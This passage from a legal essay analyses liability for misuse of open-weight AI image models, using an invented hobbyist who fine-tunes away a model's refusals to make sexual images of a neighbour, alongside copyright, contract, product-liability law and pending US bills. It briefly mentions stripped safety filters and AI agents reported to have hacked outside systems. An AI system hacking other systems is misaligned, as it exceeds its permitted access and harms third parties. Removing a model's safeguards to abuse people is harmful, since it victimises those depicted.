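- Copyright protects the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, which people cannot read either. But a programmer wrote the source code, and another program translated it into those digits. Nobody writes weights in this way.
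- The developer may have selected the training data creatively, and US law can protect an original selection. However, collecting whatever is available on the internet is not very creative, and the model is usually not similar enough to the dataset to count as an adaptation of it.
- A model may have memorised texts that the developer owns. But developers are defending themselves against authors who say that models contain copies of their books, and would be reluctant to make the same argument.
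- Copyright probably does protect the program that runs the model. But that program is fairly simple, and users can replace it with another.

Henderson and Lemley are predicting how courts will apply rules from other areas, so a court could disagree. The case for human authorship is perhaps strongest for a small model whose developer wrote all the training examples by hand, though even that developer does not choose the values of the weights.

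Scholars they cite have raised similar doubts about Canadian and EU law. The EU, unlike the United States, also has a separate right for databases that took a substantial investment to make. But EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, which hardly describes a model's weights.

### *Jacobsen v. Katzer*

The leading US case on enforcing open-source licences is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran a project that published free software for controlling model trains. A competitor copied parts of it into a commercial product but left out the authors' names and other notices that the licence required. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, held that these requirements were conditions of the copyright permission and not merely promises. Someone who copied the software without meeting them could therefore be infringing copyright.

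This distinction matters because a promise binds only the person who made it, while copyright binds everyone. Infringers can't defend themselves by saying they never agreed to the licence, because without it they had no right to copy the work. BigCode's wording fits this reasoning well because it makes compliance a condition of the grant.

But *Jacobsen* was about copyrighted software. If copyright does not protect weights, the user never needed the developer's permission, though the developer can still threaten to withdraw it.

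Even if copyright did protect weights, it might not support every use restriction. *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) was about a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically, against the game's terms. Another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held that breaking such a term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distributing the work. The hobbyist in the invented case distributed a modified copy without the required restrictions, which is close to what happened in *Jacobsen*, but using a model to make an abusive image has much less to do with copying the model.

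### Whether the user agreed

A developer without a copyright can still rely on contract, but it has to show that the user agreed. US courts usually accept online agreement if the terms were easy to notice. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit distinguished three common arrangements. Terms are enforceable if a user must click to accept them, but not if they merely appear somewhere on a website. A notice beside a sign-in button, which tells users that they accept the terms by continuing, falls in between.

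Meta and Stability AI meet the strictest standard on their official download pages, where people have to click to accept the terms. But others often upload the same models elsewhere and change the terms or leave them out. A person who downloads one of those copies may never learn that the developer had terms, let alone agree to them.

Another court took a similar approach to public web pages in *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had collected public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and Meta argued that this violated its terms of use. The court rejected the claim because Bright Data could see the posts without logging in or using an account covered by the terms.

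### Can copyright law override the contract?

In the United States, contract law is mostly state law, while copyright law is federal. Section 301(a) of the Copyright Act pre-empts, or displaces, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, such as a right to stop others from copying a work. Pre-emption can also defeat claims over material that copyright does not protect, because Congress deliberately left some of that material free for anyone to use. So a developer's contract claim may be pre-empted even if the developer concedes that it has no copyright in the weights.

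Courts usually ask whether a contract claim contains an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. The federal appeals courts disagree about whether the user's agreement counts as such an element.

*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the strongest precedent for developers. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings with terms that barred commercial use, and Matthew Zeidenberg put the listings online as a business. The Seventh Circuit enforced the terms, reasoning that a contract affects only the people who made it and so does not create a right like copyright. Many other courts have followed this decision.

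The Second Circuit, in New York, took a different approach in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of breaching its terms of service by copying the transcriptions. Genius did not own the copyright in the songs. The court held that the Copyright Act displaced the claim because Genius was trying to use a contract to control copying.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup of a federal court in California asked the broader question of whether enforcing the contract would frustrate Congress's goals. Bright Data had copied public posts from X, formerly Twitter, and sold the data. Alsup ruled against X for three reasons. Users had given X permission to display their posts but no right to exclude others from them. X's terms would have overridden fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. The terms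 would also have restricted material that Congress meant to leave free, such as usernames and counts of likes. Alsup was particularly concerned that X was imposing standard terms on hundreds of millions of people, and he treated this differently from a contract that two experienced parties negotiate.

Henderson and Lemley expect courts that follow these decisions to be least willing to enforce bans on competition. Like Genius, a developer that forbids people to train rival models on its model's output is trying to control the copying of material it does not own. Such a ban may also violate antitrust law. And a developer that relied on fair use to train on other people's work would be asking a court to deny its competitors the same freedom.

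Henderson and Lemley give responsible-use terms a better chance of surviving, because these concern what people do with a model more than whether they copy it. A ban on impersonation, for example, protects people's privacy and their control over their own identity. In *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), surfers sued a clothing company that had used a photograph of them in an advertising campaign and sold T-shirts like the ones they wore in it. Copyright law did not displace their claim, because the company had exploited their identities and not just reproduced a picture. Henderson and Lemley think that specific terms far removed from copying may survive in some courts, though even these could fail if other judges adopt Alsup's approach.

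To support a claim for copyright infringement, a restriction must be closely connected to copying, but that connection would lead to pre-emption of a contract claim. If copyright does not protect weights, developers have only the contract claim. A ban on abusive images is then easier to defend than the duty to include the ban when sharing a copy, but developers depend on that duty to reach later users.

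Henderson and Lemley only partly regret this. A company that writes terms of use makes rules for the public without a vote, and it may enforce the terms that protect its profits before those that protect other people. Some restrictions could also do harm, such as a blanket ban on medical diagnosis if many developers adopted it. But a private company could forbid by contract some hate speech and disinformation that the US Constitution prevents the government from banning. On balance, they would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to prohibit.

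Henderson and Lemley also doubt that other federal laws can fill the gap. Suppose a model comes with a filter against sexual images, and users remove it to make such images of real people. Henderson and Lemley do not think this counts as hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court limited the relevant part of that law to people who enter areas of a computer system that are closed to them, and these users already have the whole model. The Copyright Office has taken the view that fine-tuning around a model's safeguards does not break the 1998 ban on getting round digital locks.

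### A statute that requires licence terms

Legislators can make a licence term more effective by requiring it and attaching penalties. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires certain AI providers to put a hidden label in the images, video and audio their systems create. The label must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation, where feasible and reasonable, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

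If the provider licenses its system, the contract must require the licensee to preserve the system's ability to add the label. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

The act applies to generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. The California Legislature's *AB-853 California AI Transparency Act* (2025) amended it in October 2025 but left the section on licences unchanged. According to the National Law Review, the amendment postponed the start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The Review also reports that providers face a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and that each day counts as a separate violation. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that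 the first requirements took effect on 2 August.

Henderson and Lemley, who wrote before that date, doubt that the required term will achieve much for open-weight models, since it may be unenforceable as a contract. But the act itself also requires licensees to stop after revocation, and it allows California's Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels to seek a court order against a licensee who carries on. These public lawyers would therefore have an argument that does not depend on copyright in the weights.

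BigScience's licence and Apache 2.0 both grant an irrevocable copyright permission, so a provider covered by the act could hardly use either licence unchanged and still revoke it within 96 hours.

The act is of limited use in the invented case mainly because it protects a label that shows where an image came from and does not forbid any kind of image. If the hobbyist's modified model still added the label, the hobbyist would comply with this part of the act while breaking the company's ban on sexual images. The act also depends on the provider knowing that a licensee has disabled the label, which an open-weight developer may never find out. The duty to stop falls on a "third-party licensee", so it is unclear whether the act covers somebody who took an unlicensed copy from a stranger. California could likewise require licences to ban sexual images of real people, but it would be simpler to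 prohibit making them.

### The hobbyist and the third person

Suppose the company used a licence like BigCode's and added its own ban on sexual images of real people. The hobbyist breached this licence by fine-tuning the model to make those images, because fine-tuning counts as use, and again by republishing it without the ban.

If the hobbyist clicked to accept the terms, the company has a plausible contract claim, which is stronger in Chicago than in New York. The company would still have to find the hobbyist and prove its own loss, which may be small or hard to measure because the neighbour suffered the injury. A court could order the hobbyist to take the modified model down, but other people could keep the copies they already had.

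The company's licence is harder to enforce against the third person, who never saw it. Courts have sometimes held the next owner of a particular object or piece of software to the original contract terms, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would work for models. If copyright protected the weights, the company could sue the third person for copying them without permission, even though this person had agreed to nothing. Without copyright, the company probably has no claim under its licence against the third person, who did the most direct harm.

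The neighbour has no easy way to enforce the ban either. Someone outside a contract can normally enforce it only if the parties meant to give them that right, and BigCode's licence gives no such right to victims. The neighbour could rely on other laws, such as those against making or sharing intimate images without consent, but what the company wrote in its licence would not matter under those laws.

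The licence more clearly affects blame, because a hobbyist who accepted it broke a promise as well as helping somebody to abuse the neighbour. Contractor and colleagues concede that people cannot refuse such terms and still get the benefits of the model, so the promise is not fully free. That would be a reasonable objection to a ban on competing with the company, but not to a ban on making sexual images of people without their consent.

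BigCode's licence also excludes most of the developer's liability to users, but this would not bind the neighbour, who could still claim that the model was defective or that the developer was careless to publish it.

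## Third view: developers answer for misuse they could foresee

In the invented case, the neighbour cannot show that the company wanted anyone to make the images, and has no rights under the company's licence. Supporters of the third view think the neighbour may still have a good claim. They argue that if a reasonable company would have expected this misuse and could have made it much harder without an unreasonable burden, the company had a duty to do so, whatever it wrote about the model's purpose.

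US courts adopted a rule like this for cars in the 1960s, after one of them had rejected it.

### What a car is for

Roy Evans was driving a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon across an intersection when another car hit it from the left. The side collapsed and fatally injured him. In a lawsuit on behalf of his family, the plaintiff blamed the car's X-shaped frame, which had no steel rails along the sides. In the Seventh Circuit's *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), two of the three judges ruled for General Motors. They reasoned that a car's intended purpose does not include collisions, even if the manufacturer can foresee them. They compared this to people driving into water, which General Motors could also foresee without having a duty to fit its cars with pontoons.

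The third judge, Roger Kiley, pointed out that traffic accidents were killing more than 45,000 Americans a year. He thought General Motors owed buyers reasonable protection against predictable accidents that a careful driver could not avoid. The company evidently knew how to provide it, since it had advertised the side rails on its 1959 Oldsmobile as giving "added protection".

The same argument came before a different appeals court two years later. Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision pushed the steering mechanism into his head. General Motors again argued that it did not make cars for collisions. The Eighth Circuit, in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), called this view of intended use "much too narrow and unrealistic". Some cars on public roads will inevitably crash, and the court cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds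 of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills somebody. General Motors did not have to build an accident-proof car, but it had to take reasonable care to limit injuries in a collision.

Most courts followed *Larsen*, and the Seventh Circuit itself abandoned *Evans* in 1977, in *Huff v. White Motor Corporation*. The reasoning also helped bystanders who, like the neighbour, had never used the product. In *Green v. Volkswagen of America Inc*, a court cited *Larsen* when it held that Volkswagen's distributor owed a duty to a bystander, because children would often play near its parked buses.

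*Larsen* does not fully cover fine-tuning, though. Crashes happen in the course of ordinary driving, whereas making sexual images of a neighbour is deliberate, and the hobbyist had to change the model first. The Seventh Circuit's 1967 decision in *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* involved something closer to deliberate misuse. A speeding driver had injured Schemel, who blamed General Motors for building and advertising such a powerful car. The court held that the company did not have to conceal the car's power in case a "wantonly negligent driver" misused it. One judge agreed only because *Evans* bound the court, so the decision has lost some of its authority, but *Larsen* still hardly makes carmakers answer for everyone who drives too fast.

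### A reasonable alternative design

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and it varies by state. Many states use a test from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, professors and lawyers. Under this test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. Courts in some states consider whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, either as well or instead.

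The injured person therefore has to propose a better design. For side-impact crashes, this was a frame with side rails. For an image model, it might be the same model trained without sexual images. The stated purpose still matters a little, because it helps a court judge what the product is good for and how much of that value the safer design would lose.

The comparison resembles a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under the formula, a person must take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If the precaution would prevent only some of the harm, its burden is compared with that part alone.

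Suppose it would cost the company $200,000 to remove the sexual images, including any loss of quality in the model. Of the million people who download the model, about a hundred would use it to abuse someone, and each case would do $50,000 worth of harm. If removing the images would stop ten of the hundred abusers, it would prevent $500,000 of harm, and the company should have removed them. If people could restore the missing ability so easily that removing the images would stop only one abuser, it would prevent $50,000 of harm, and the company could reasonably leave them in.

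So a developer can foresee a great deal of harm and still not have a defective design. The neighbour must also show that a safer design would probably have prevented this particular injury, which is difficult because the hobbyist had the skill and patience to fine-tune a model.

### What a warning can do

A product can also be defective if its maker fails to warn people about a foreseeable risk. In *Spruill v. Boyle-Midway* (1962), which the court cited in *Larsen*, a baby died after drinking furniture polish. The manufacturer argued that nobody was supposed to drink it. An appeals court upheld a verdict for the family because a company that sells household polish should expect small children to get hold of it, and the warning on the label was easy to miss.

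Warnings work only on people who would heed them, and the hobbyist already knew what the modified model would do. Warnings are more useful to modifiers who mean no harm. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on medical notes may not realise that this can weaken the model's refusals. If the developer knows this and leaves it out of the model card, someone injured by the clinic's chatbot could have a decent claim for failure to warn. A list of forbidden uses would not help the developer much here, because it doesn't describe what may go wrong.

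### When somebody else commits the crime

The neighbour could also sue for ordinary negligence, which concerns the company's conduct more than the product. The company would reply that other people chose to commit the wrong. US courts often accept this reply, but they make an exception when the risk of that kind of crime was part of what made the conduct careless. For example, someone who agrees to lock up a building but leaves it open can't easily avoid liability for a theft by blaming the burglar.

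In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), for example, a man paid an internet investigation firm to find out where a young woman worked, then went there and killed her. New Hampshire's highest court held that such a firm must take reasonable care before it sells personal information, because stalking is a foreseeable result.

Companies that sell to the general public have done better in court. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people who had been shot argued that gun makers should have supervised their dealers more closely. New York's highest court held that the makers had no such duty. It considered their connection to the shootings too remote and was reluctant to expose so many companies to claims from so many people. It added that foreseeing a harm does not by itself create a duty to prevent it.

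*Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999) may be the best precedent for developers. After terrorists used fertiliser in the 1993 World Trade Center bomb, the center's owner sued the fertiliser makers, arguing that additives would have made the fertiliser harder to turn into an explosive. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim because the fertiliser was not dangerous in that way until the bombers altered it, and because the makers could not reasonably have foreseen the attack.

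Fine-tuning is also an alteration, but the abuse of image models is much harder to call unforeseeable. Given what Casper and colleagues report about synthetic images of child sexual abuse, a company that publishes an image model now has every reason to expect sexual misuse of some kind. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI, similarly argued in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that only the first company whose AI agents broke into outside computer systems could say it had not known what its model could do. Kajunju was discussing a criminal law that requires knowledge or intent. The argument fits negligence better, because a court deciding a negligence claim can also consider what the company *should* have known.

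This changes the result for the company that noticed, before publishing a new version, that many of its downloads came from forums where people trade sexual images of celebrities. Under *Cox*, the company was safer saying nothing, but in a negligence case the download figures are evidence against it whether or not it said anything.

### The EU's new directive

In the EU, the neighbour would not have to prove that the company was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes even careful manufacturers pay for damage that their defective products cause. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December in the original text). Member states apply it through national laws, which may be stricter or more lenient than the directive only where it allows.

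The new directive expressly lists software as a product, which the old one did not. Its recitals, the numbered preamble paragraphs that courts use to interpret the articles, add that software includes AI systems and that their developers count as manufacturers. The recitals also exclude mere information, such as the contents of an e-book or source code on its own. Weights seem much closer to software than to an e-book, because a computer runs them to produce an image and nobody reads them, though a developer could argue that a file of weights is only information.

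A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Under Article 7, courts must consider all the circumstances, including:

- the product's design, labelling and instructions
- its reasonably foreseeable use
- the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after release
- the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it
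- the relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity
- the special needs of the people it is intended for.

Recital 30 sets an objective test, based on what the public at large is entitled to expect rather than what one buyer hopes for. A court should consider the manufacturer's intended purpose as one of several factors. Under Recital 31, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a company cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Banning a use in the licence would presumably not avoid liability either. Article 15 prevents any contract term from limiting what the company owes an injured person.

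The directive also makes defects easier to prove. An injured person with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test results or records of how it chose the training data. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product is defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. The company may try to rebut either presumption.

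### Does foreseeable use include crime?

The directive is unclear about deliberate misuse. According to Recital 31, foreseeable use includes misuse "that is not unreasonable under the circumstances". Its examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of children. Neither resembles an adult deliberately making sexual images of a neighbour.

Recital 46 is worse for the neighbour. It describes foreseeable use as what can result from "lawful and readily predictable" human behaviour. If making the images is illegal, this wording seems to exclude it, however predictable it was. But the recital explains a narrow rule about obvious malfunctions, such as a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A court could decide that the definition applies only to that rule, or that foreseeable use is just one of the items listed in Article 7.

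Other parts of the directive assume that manufacturers must guard against some crimes. Under Article 13, a company's liability is not reduced because a third party's act helped cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity weakness in a product, which is usually a crime.

These provisions can be reconciled. Article 13 applies only to a product that is already defective, so the court must first decide what safety the public could expect. People expect a home router to keep intruders out, so a router that lets them in is defective even though only a criminal would exploit the flaw. A kitchen knife is not defective just because it can be used to stab someone, since people expect that of a knife. The neighbour has to persuade the court that an image model is more like the router.

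This argument has some merit, because an image model can be good at landscapes without being good at naked bodies, whereas a knife that cuts bread will also cut people. If the company advertised safeguards against sexual images, that could strengthen the argument, since the public could reasonably expect them to work. But the router's owner is the intruder's victim, while the model's user causes the harm, and product liability has mostly protected people from products that fail, not from products that do what their users want.

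The neighbour's task would be much easier if EU or national law required models to have safeguards against such images. A court would then presume that a model without them was defective, provided lawmakers intended the requirement to prevent this kind of damage.

### Free models and commercial activity

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course ...". This exempts a student who publishes a small model as a hobby, but it may not exempt a company that publishes a model free of charge.

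The model may not count as open source. Recital 14 describes software whose source code is openly available and which anyone may freely use, change and share. Developers of open-weight models often keep the training code and data private, and a licence with use restrictions does not let people use the model freely. A company whose licence bans sexual images to protect the public could lose an exemption it might have had under Apache 2.0.

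The release may also be commercial even though nobody pays for it, because the directive's definition of commercial supply expressly includes free products. Under Recital 14, software is commercial if it is supplied in exchange for money or, in most cases, personal data, but the recital doesn't cover a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products from the same day in October 2024, has recitals that cover a similar case. They list providing a platform through which the manufacturer makes money from other services as one sign of commercial activity. A court might well apply that reasoning to a company whose free models bring in paying customers.

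### Which injuries count

The directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except the product itself and property that people use only for their work
- destroyed or corrupted data, unless people use the data for professional purposes.

Someone who proves one of these can also recover the financial losses that follow, such as the cost of therapy, and, if national law provides for it, compensation for pain or distress. But under Recital 24, a violation of privacy, discrimination or a purely financial loss is not enough by itself. The neighbour's claim therefore depends on the doctor's diagnosis. Another victim who was equally humiliated by the same images but not ill would have to rely on other laws.

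US law can be even stricter. Many states limit claims for psychological injury when the defendant was merely careless and nobody suffered or risked physical harm. Product liability has traditionally required physical injury or property damage.

### Is AI a product in the United States?

US courts have not settled whether AI is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial, blaming the algorithm for the release of a man accused of killing her son. The Third Circuit held that the algorithm was not a product under New Jersey law, because it was not a tangible object or anything like one, and the foundation had not distributed it commercially. A non-profit developer of open-weight models could make both arguments.

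A federal judge in Florida was more receptive in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with chatbots sued the company that ran them. The judge let the product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the chatbots expressed. This was an early ruling about a hosted service, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The ruling does not settle how a court would treat model weights that the developer no longer runs.

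Several bills would answer some of these questions, but none had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, comes closest to the third view. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law and make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about the product. Developers would also be strictly liable, meaning without proof of carelessness, for a defective system that is unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The bill's definition of design includes the choice of training data and "unexpected skills or behaviors". Most of this is ordinary product law. Leake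 & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of it to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of state legislators and businesses.

The bill uses intended purpose mainly to decide when people other than the developer are liable. A deployer, which includes anyone who uses a system for personal ends, would be liable like a developer for intentionally misusing the system "contrary to its intended use". If the developer states no intended use, a court would infer one from the system's target market and how the developer distributed it. A clear statement of purpose would help a victim sue the person who misused the system, but the developer would still be liable for foreseeable misuse.

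Later proposals are mostly about AI systems that act on their own. On 30 September 2026, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing about AI agents that had hacked outside systems, and he promoted a bill with Senator Chris Murphy. Early the next day, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) still called the bill upcoming, but the senators had introduced it by that evening, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

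Press accounts differ on the bill's standard for liability. Roll Call describes liability for "reckless design", which usually means ignoring a known risk. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a report in Chinese, describes a lower threshold, under which a developer would face civil and even criminal liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Under either standard, the bill would not help the neighbour, because it amends the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and making an image is not hacking.

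Other proposals are at an earlier stage:

- In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a "duty of care" for AI developers, as Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported. Companies would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, which would leave out an injury to one person.
- On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.
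- The SAFE AI Act began as an outline, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced on 19 November. By 4 December it was a discussion draft, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

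The meaning of "unintended" could determine whether the draft covers the neighbour's injury. The hobbyist's model did exactly what its user asked, so the draft would not cover the injury if "unintended" refers to the user's wishes, but it might if the word refers to the original developer's wishes.

In *Evans*, the majority thought only a legislature should require safer cars, and opponents of AI liability can make the same argument about models. Kiley replied that possible future legislation was no reason to refuse an injured person a trial now. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, took a similar position at the September hearing. According to Roll Call, Ohm said existing state tort law was flexible enough to apply to AI, but also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

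### The burden on open developers

Liability for foreseeable misuse would probably be hardest on developers who publish their weights. A company that hosts its own model can limit its losses by cutting off abusers and add the expected cost of lawsuits to its price, as carmakers do. An open-weight developer can do neither for copies people already have, and someone could sue it years later over a model that earned it nothing.

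Developers also gain little from the good their models do. If a hospital saves lives with a free model, the developer gets no share of the benefit, but under a broad liability rule it would pay when someone else used the same model to do harm. It might then withhold a model whose benefits greatly exceed its harms. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which the companies say improve defence and transparency. Heavy liability could have some of the same effects as a ban, especially on universities and small firms that cannot afford insurance.

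Supporters of liability can reply that the developer chose to give up control. A company that cannot recall its product has more reason to test it beforehand. It can keep dangerous material out of the training data, hire testers to see how harmful fine-tuning can make the model, or release the model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. If the developer does not pay for the injury, the victim often does, and the victim is usually less able to afford it and had no say in the release.

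This reply justifies a duty to take care before release better than it justifies strict liability. If a developer has done everything reasonable and abuse continues, more liability will not make that model safer, though it may compensate the victim or discourage the release. The US design test partly answers the developers' objection, because a court weighs how much usefulness a safer design would sacrifice. The EU test refers only to the safety people can expect, so the outcome depends much more on whether judges think the public should expect a free, modifiable model to resist abuse.

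### The neighbour's two lawsuits

In the United States, the neighbour's claim against the company would probably fail today. A court might not treat the weights as a product, and it might follow *Arcadian* and blame only the people who altered and misused them. The neighbour would have to show that a safer design would have stopped this hobbyist. In many states, a psychological injury without physical harm would be another obstacle.

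The AI LEAD Act would remove several of these problems. It covers emotional distress and damage to reputation as well as physical injury. A developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused by a substantial modification alone, but a change does not qualify if the developer "reasonably anticipated" it. So a developer that expected people to fine-tune its model for sexual images could not easily use this defence. The neighbour would still have to prove that the design was defective.

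Under EU law, if the company released the model after 8 December 2026 as part of its business, the weights are probably a product, the diagnosed injury counts as damage, and the neighbour can sue without having used the model. The company would argue that its model was not defective when it was published and became dangerous only when the hobbyist retrained it. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but that defence is unlikely to succeed because such abuse had already been widely reported. The outcome would depend on whether the public is entitled to expect a general image model to resist this kind of retraining. On the law's present wording, the company has the slightly better argument on that point.

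The directive's rules for manufacturers do not apply to the hobbyist, who gave the modified model away and was not running a business, or to the third person, who only used it. These two most deserve blame, and the neighbour could still sue them under ordinary national law if anyone can find them. But the company is the only one of the three that the directive might oblige to pay.

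## Fourth view: responsibility passes to whoever repurposes the model

Under the EU's new directive, the neighbour may be able to claim compensation from the company but not from the hobbyist, who was not running a business. Supporters of the fourth view think the hobbyist should be liable instead, because the company made a general image model and the hobbyist turned it into a tool for making sexual images of real people. On this view, whoever repurposes a model should be responsible for what it then does, just as a workshop that converts a delivery van into a minibus should be responsible for the seats it installs.

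### Who controls what

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source website system Drupal, defends a version of this view in *Responsibility follows control*. He thinks each party should answer for the decisions it controlled. Publishing the weights divides among several parties the decisions that the provider of a closed model mostly keeps to itself. The developer controls the training, testing and release. A hosting platform controls which security checks it runs on uploaded files. Whoever builds a product decides which data and tools the model can reach and whether a person must approve its actions. Users control whether they deliberately misuse the model.

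Buytaert's main comparison is to Drupal. If somebody uses Drupal to run a fraudulent website, the project is not responsible merely because they used its code. But the project controls how it handles security flaws. When someone reports a flaw privately, Drupal's security team keeps it quiet until a fix is ready and then tells site owners to upgrade.

The comparison is slightly too favorable to model developers. Drupal only displays the fraudulent text, which the fraudster writes. But the hobbyist's model got nearly all its skill at drawing faces and bodies from the company's training, and the hobbyist added only a hundred-thousandth as much compute. The company also cannot repair copies if their owners do not want them repaired.

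Buytaert accepts that the developer controlled the decision to release the model. For a very dangerous model, that decision could be the last point at which anyone had meaningful control. Buytaert would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Ordinary fraud and abuse would not count as catastrophic. The company could therefore publish its image model, but it would still have to answer for how it tested the model and why it released it.

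So the principle of control supports sharing responsibility, but it does not show that the hobbyist's choice cancels the company's share. To show that, supporters of the fourth view need to argue that a big enough change, which lawyers call a substantial modification, produces a different product with a different maker.

### Two injuries in New York

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a 17-year-old factory worker's hand was caught in a plastic-moulding machine. Reed-Prentice had sold the machine with a safety gate that stopped it from running while the gate was open. The worker's employer, which moulded beads onto nylon cord, had cut a hole in the gate so the cord could pass through. There was evidence that Reed-Prentice knew, or should have known, that the gate got in the way of this work. A jury put 40% of the liability on Reed-Prentice.

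New York's highest court reversed the verdict. It held that a manufacturer is not liable for its design if somebody later destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". A manufacturer has to sell a safe product, but it does not have to make the safety features impossible to bypass.

The same court limited this rule in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998). Another 17-year-old, Luis Liriano, lost a hand and part of an arm in a supermarket's meat grinder. Hobart had sold the grinder in 1961 with a guard, which somebody later removed. The grinder had no warning, because Hobart only began adding them in 1962, after learning that many buyers were removing the guards. A federal appeals court asked the state court whether *Robinson* also ruled out a claim for failure to warn.

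New York's highest court answered that it did not. A manufacturer may be unable to design a machine that nobody can tamper with, but it can often easily warn people about tampering it can foresee. When a jury later divided blame between Hobart and the supermarket, it assigned Hobart 5%.

Training away a model's refusals is much like cutting a hole in the gate. Under *Robinson*, the company could admit it expected such changes and still defeat a claim about its design. This is the clearest difference between the third and fourth views. Under *Liriano*, the company would still have a duty to warn. That duty could help a patient of the clinic that weakened its model's refusals by accident, but it would not help the neighbour, because the hobbyist removed the protection on purpose.

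A developer that encourages modification has a weaker defence, though. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), falling rolls of paper injured a man on a forklift whose overhead guard had been removed. New York's highest court let the claim proceed because there was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately made the forklift usable without the guard. Stability AI's safety filter, which the company let users adjust, looks rather like that guard. Refusals that a developer trained into the weights are more like the gate in *Robinson*, even if the developer invites people to fine-tune the model for other purposes.

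*Robinson* is also a New York rule. Courts in many other states ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the change, which leads back to the third view.

### When the EU treats a modifier as the manufacturer

The European Union adopted a similar idea in Article 8 of its product liability directive. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as its manufacturer. Under Recital 40, the same principles apply to software changes and to AI systems that keep learning.

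Whether a change is substantial depends first on the relevant product safety rules. If those set no threshold, Article 4 requires both of the following:

- The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Recital 39 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) is looser than the article. It treats a change as substantial if it affects any one of "the original intended functions", the product's compliance with safety requirements or its risk profile. If the two conflict, the article prevails.

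Under either text, the original purpose has legal weight because a court measures the change against it, though it does not excuse a defect. The company said its model was for creative and research use, so it can argue that a version fine-tuned only for sexual images has a new purpose. A developer that advertised its model for every use would find this harder to argue.

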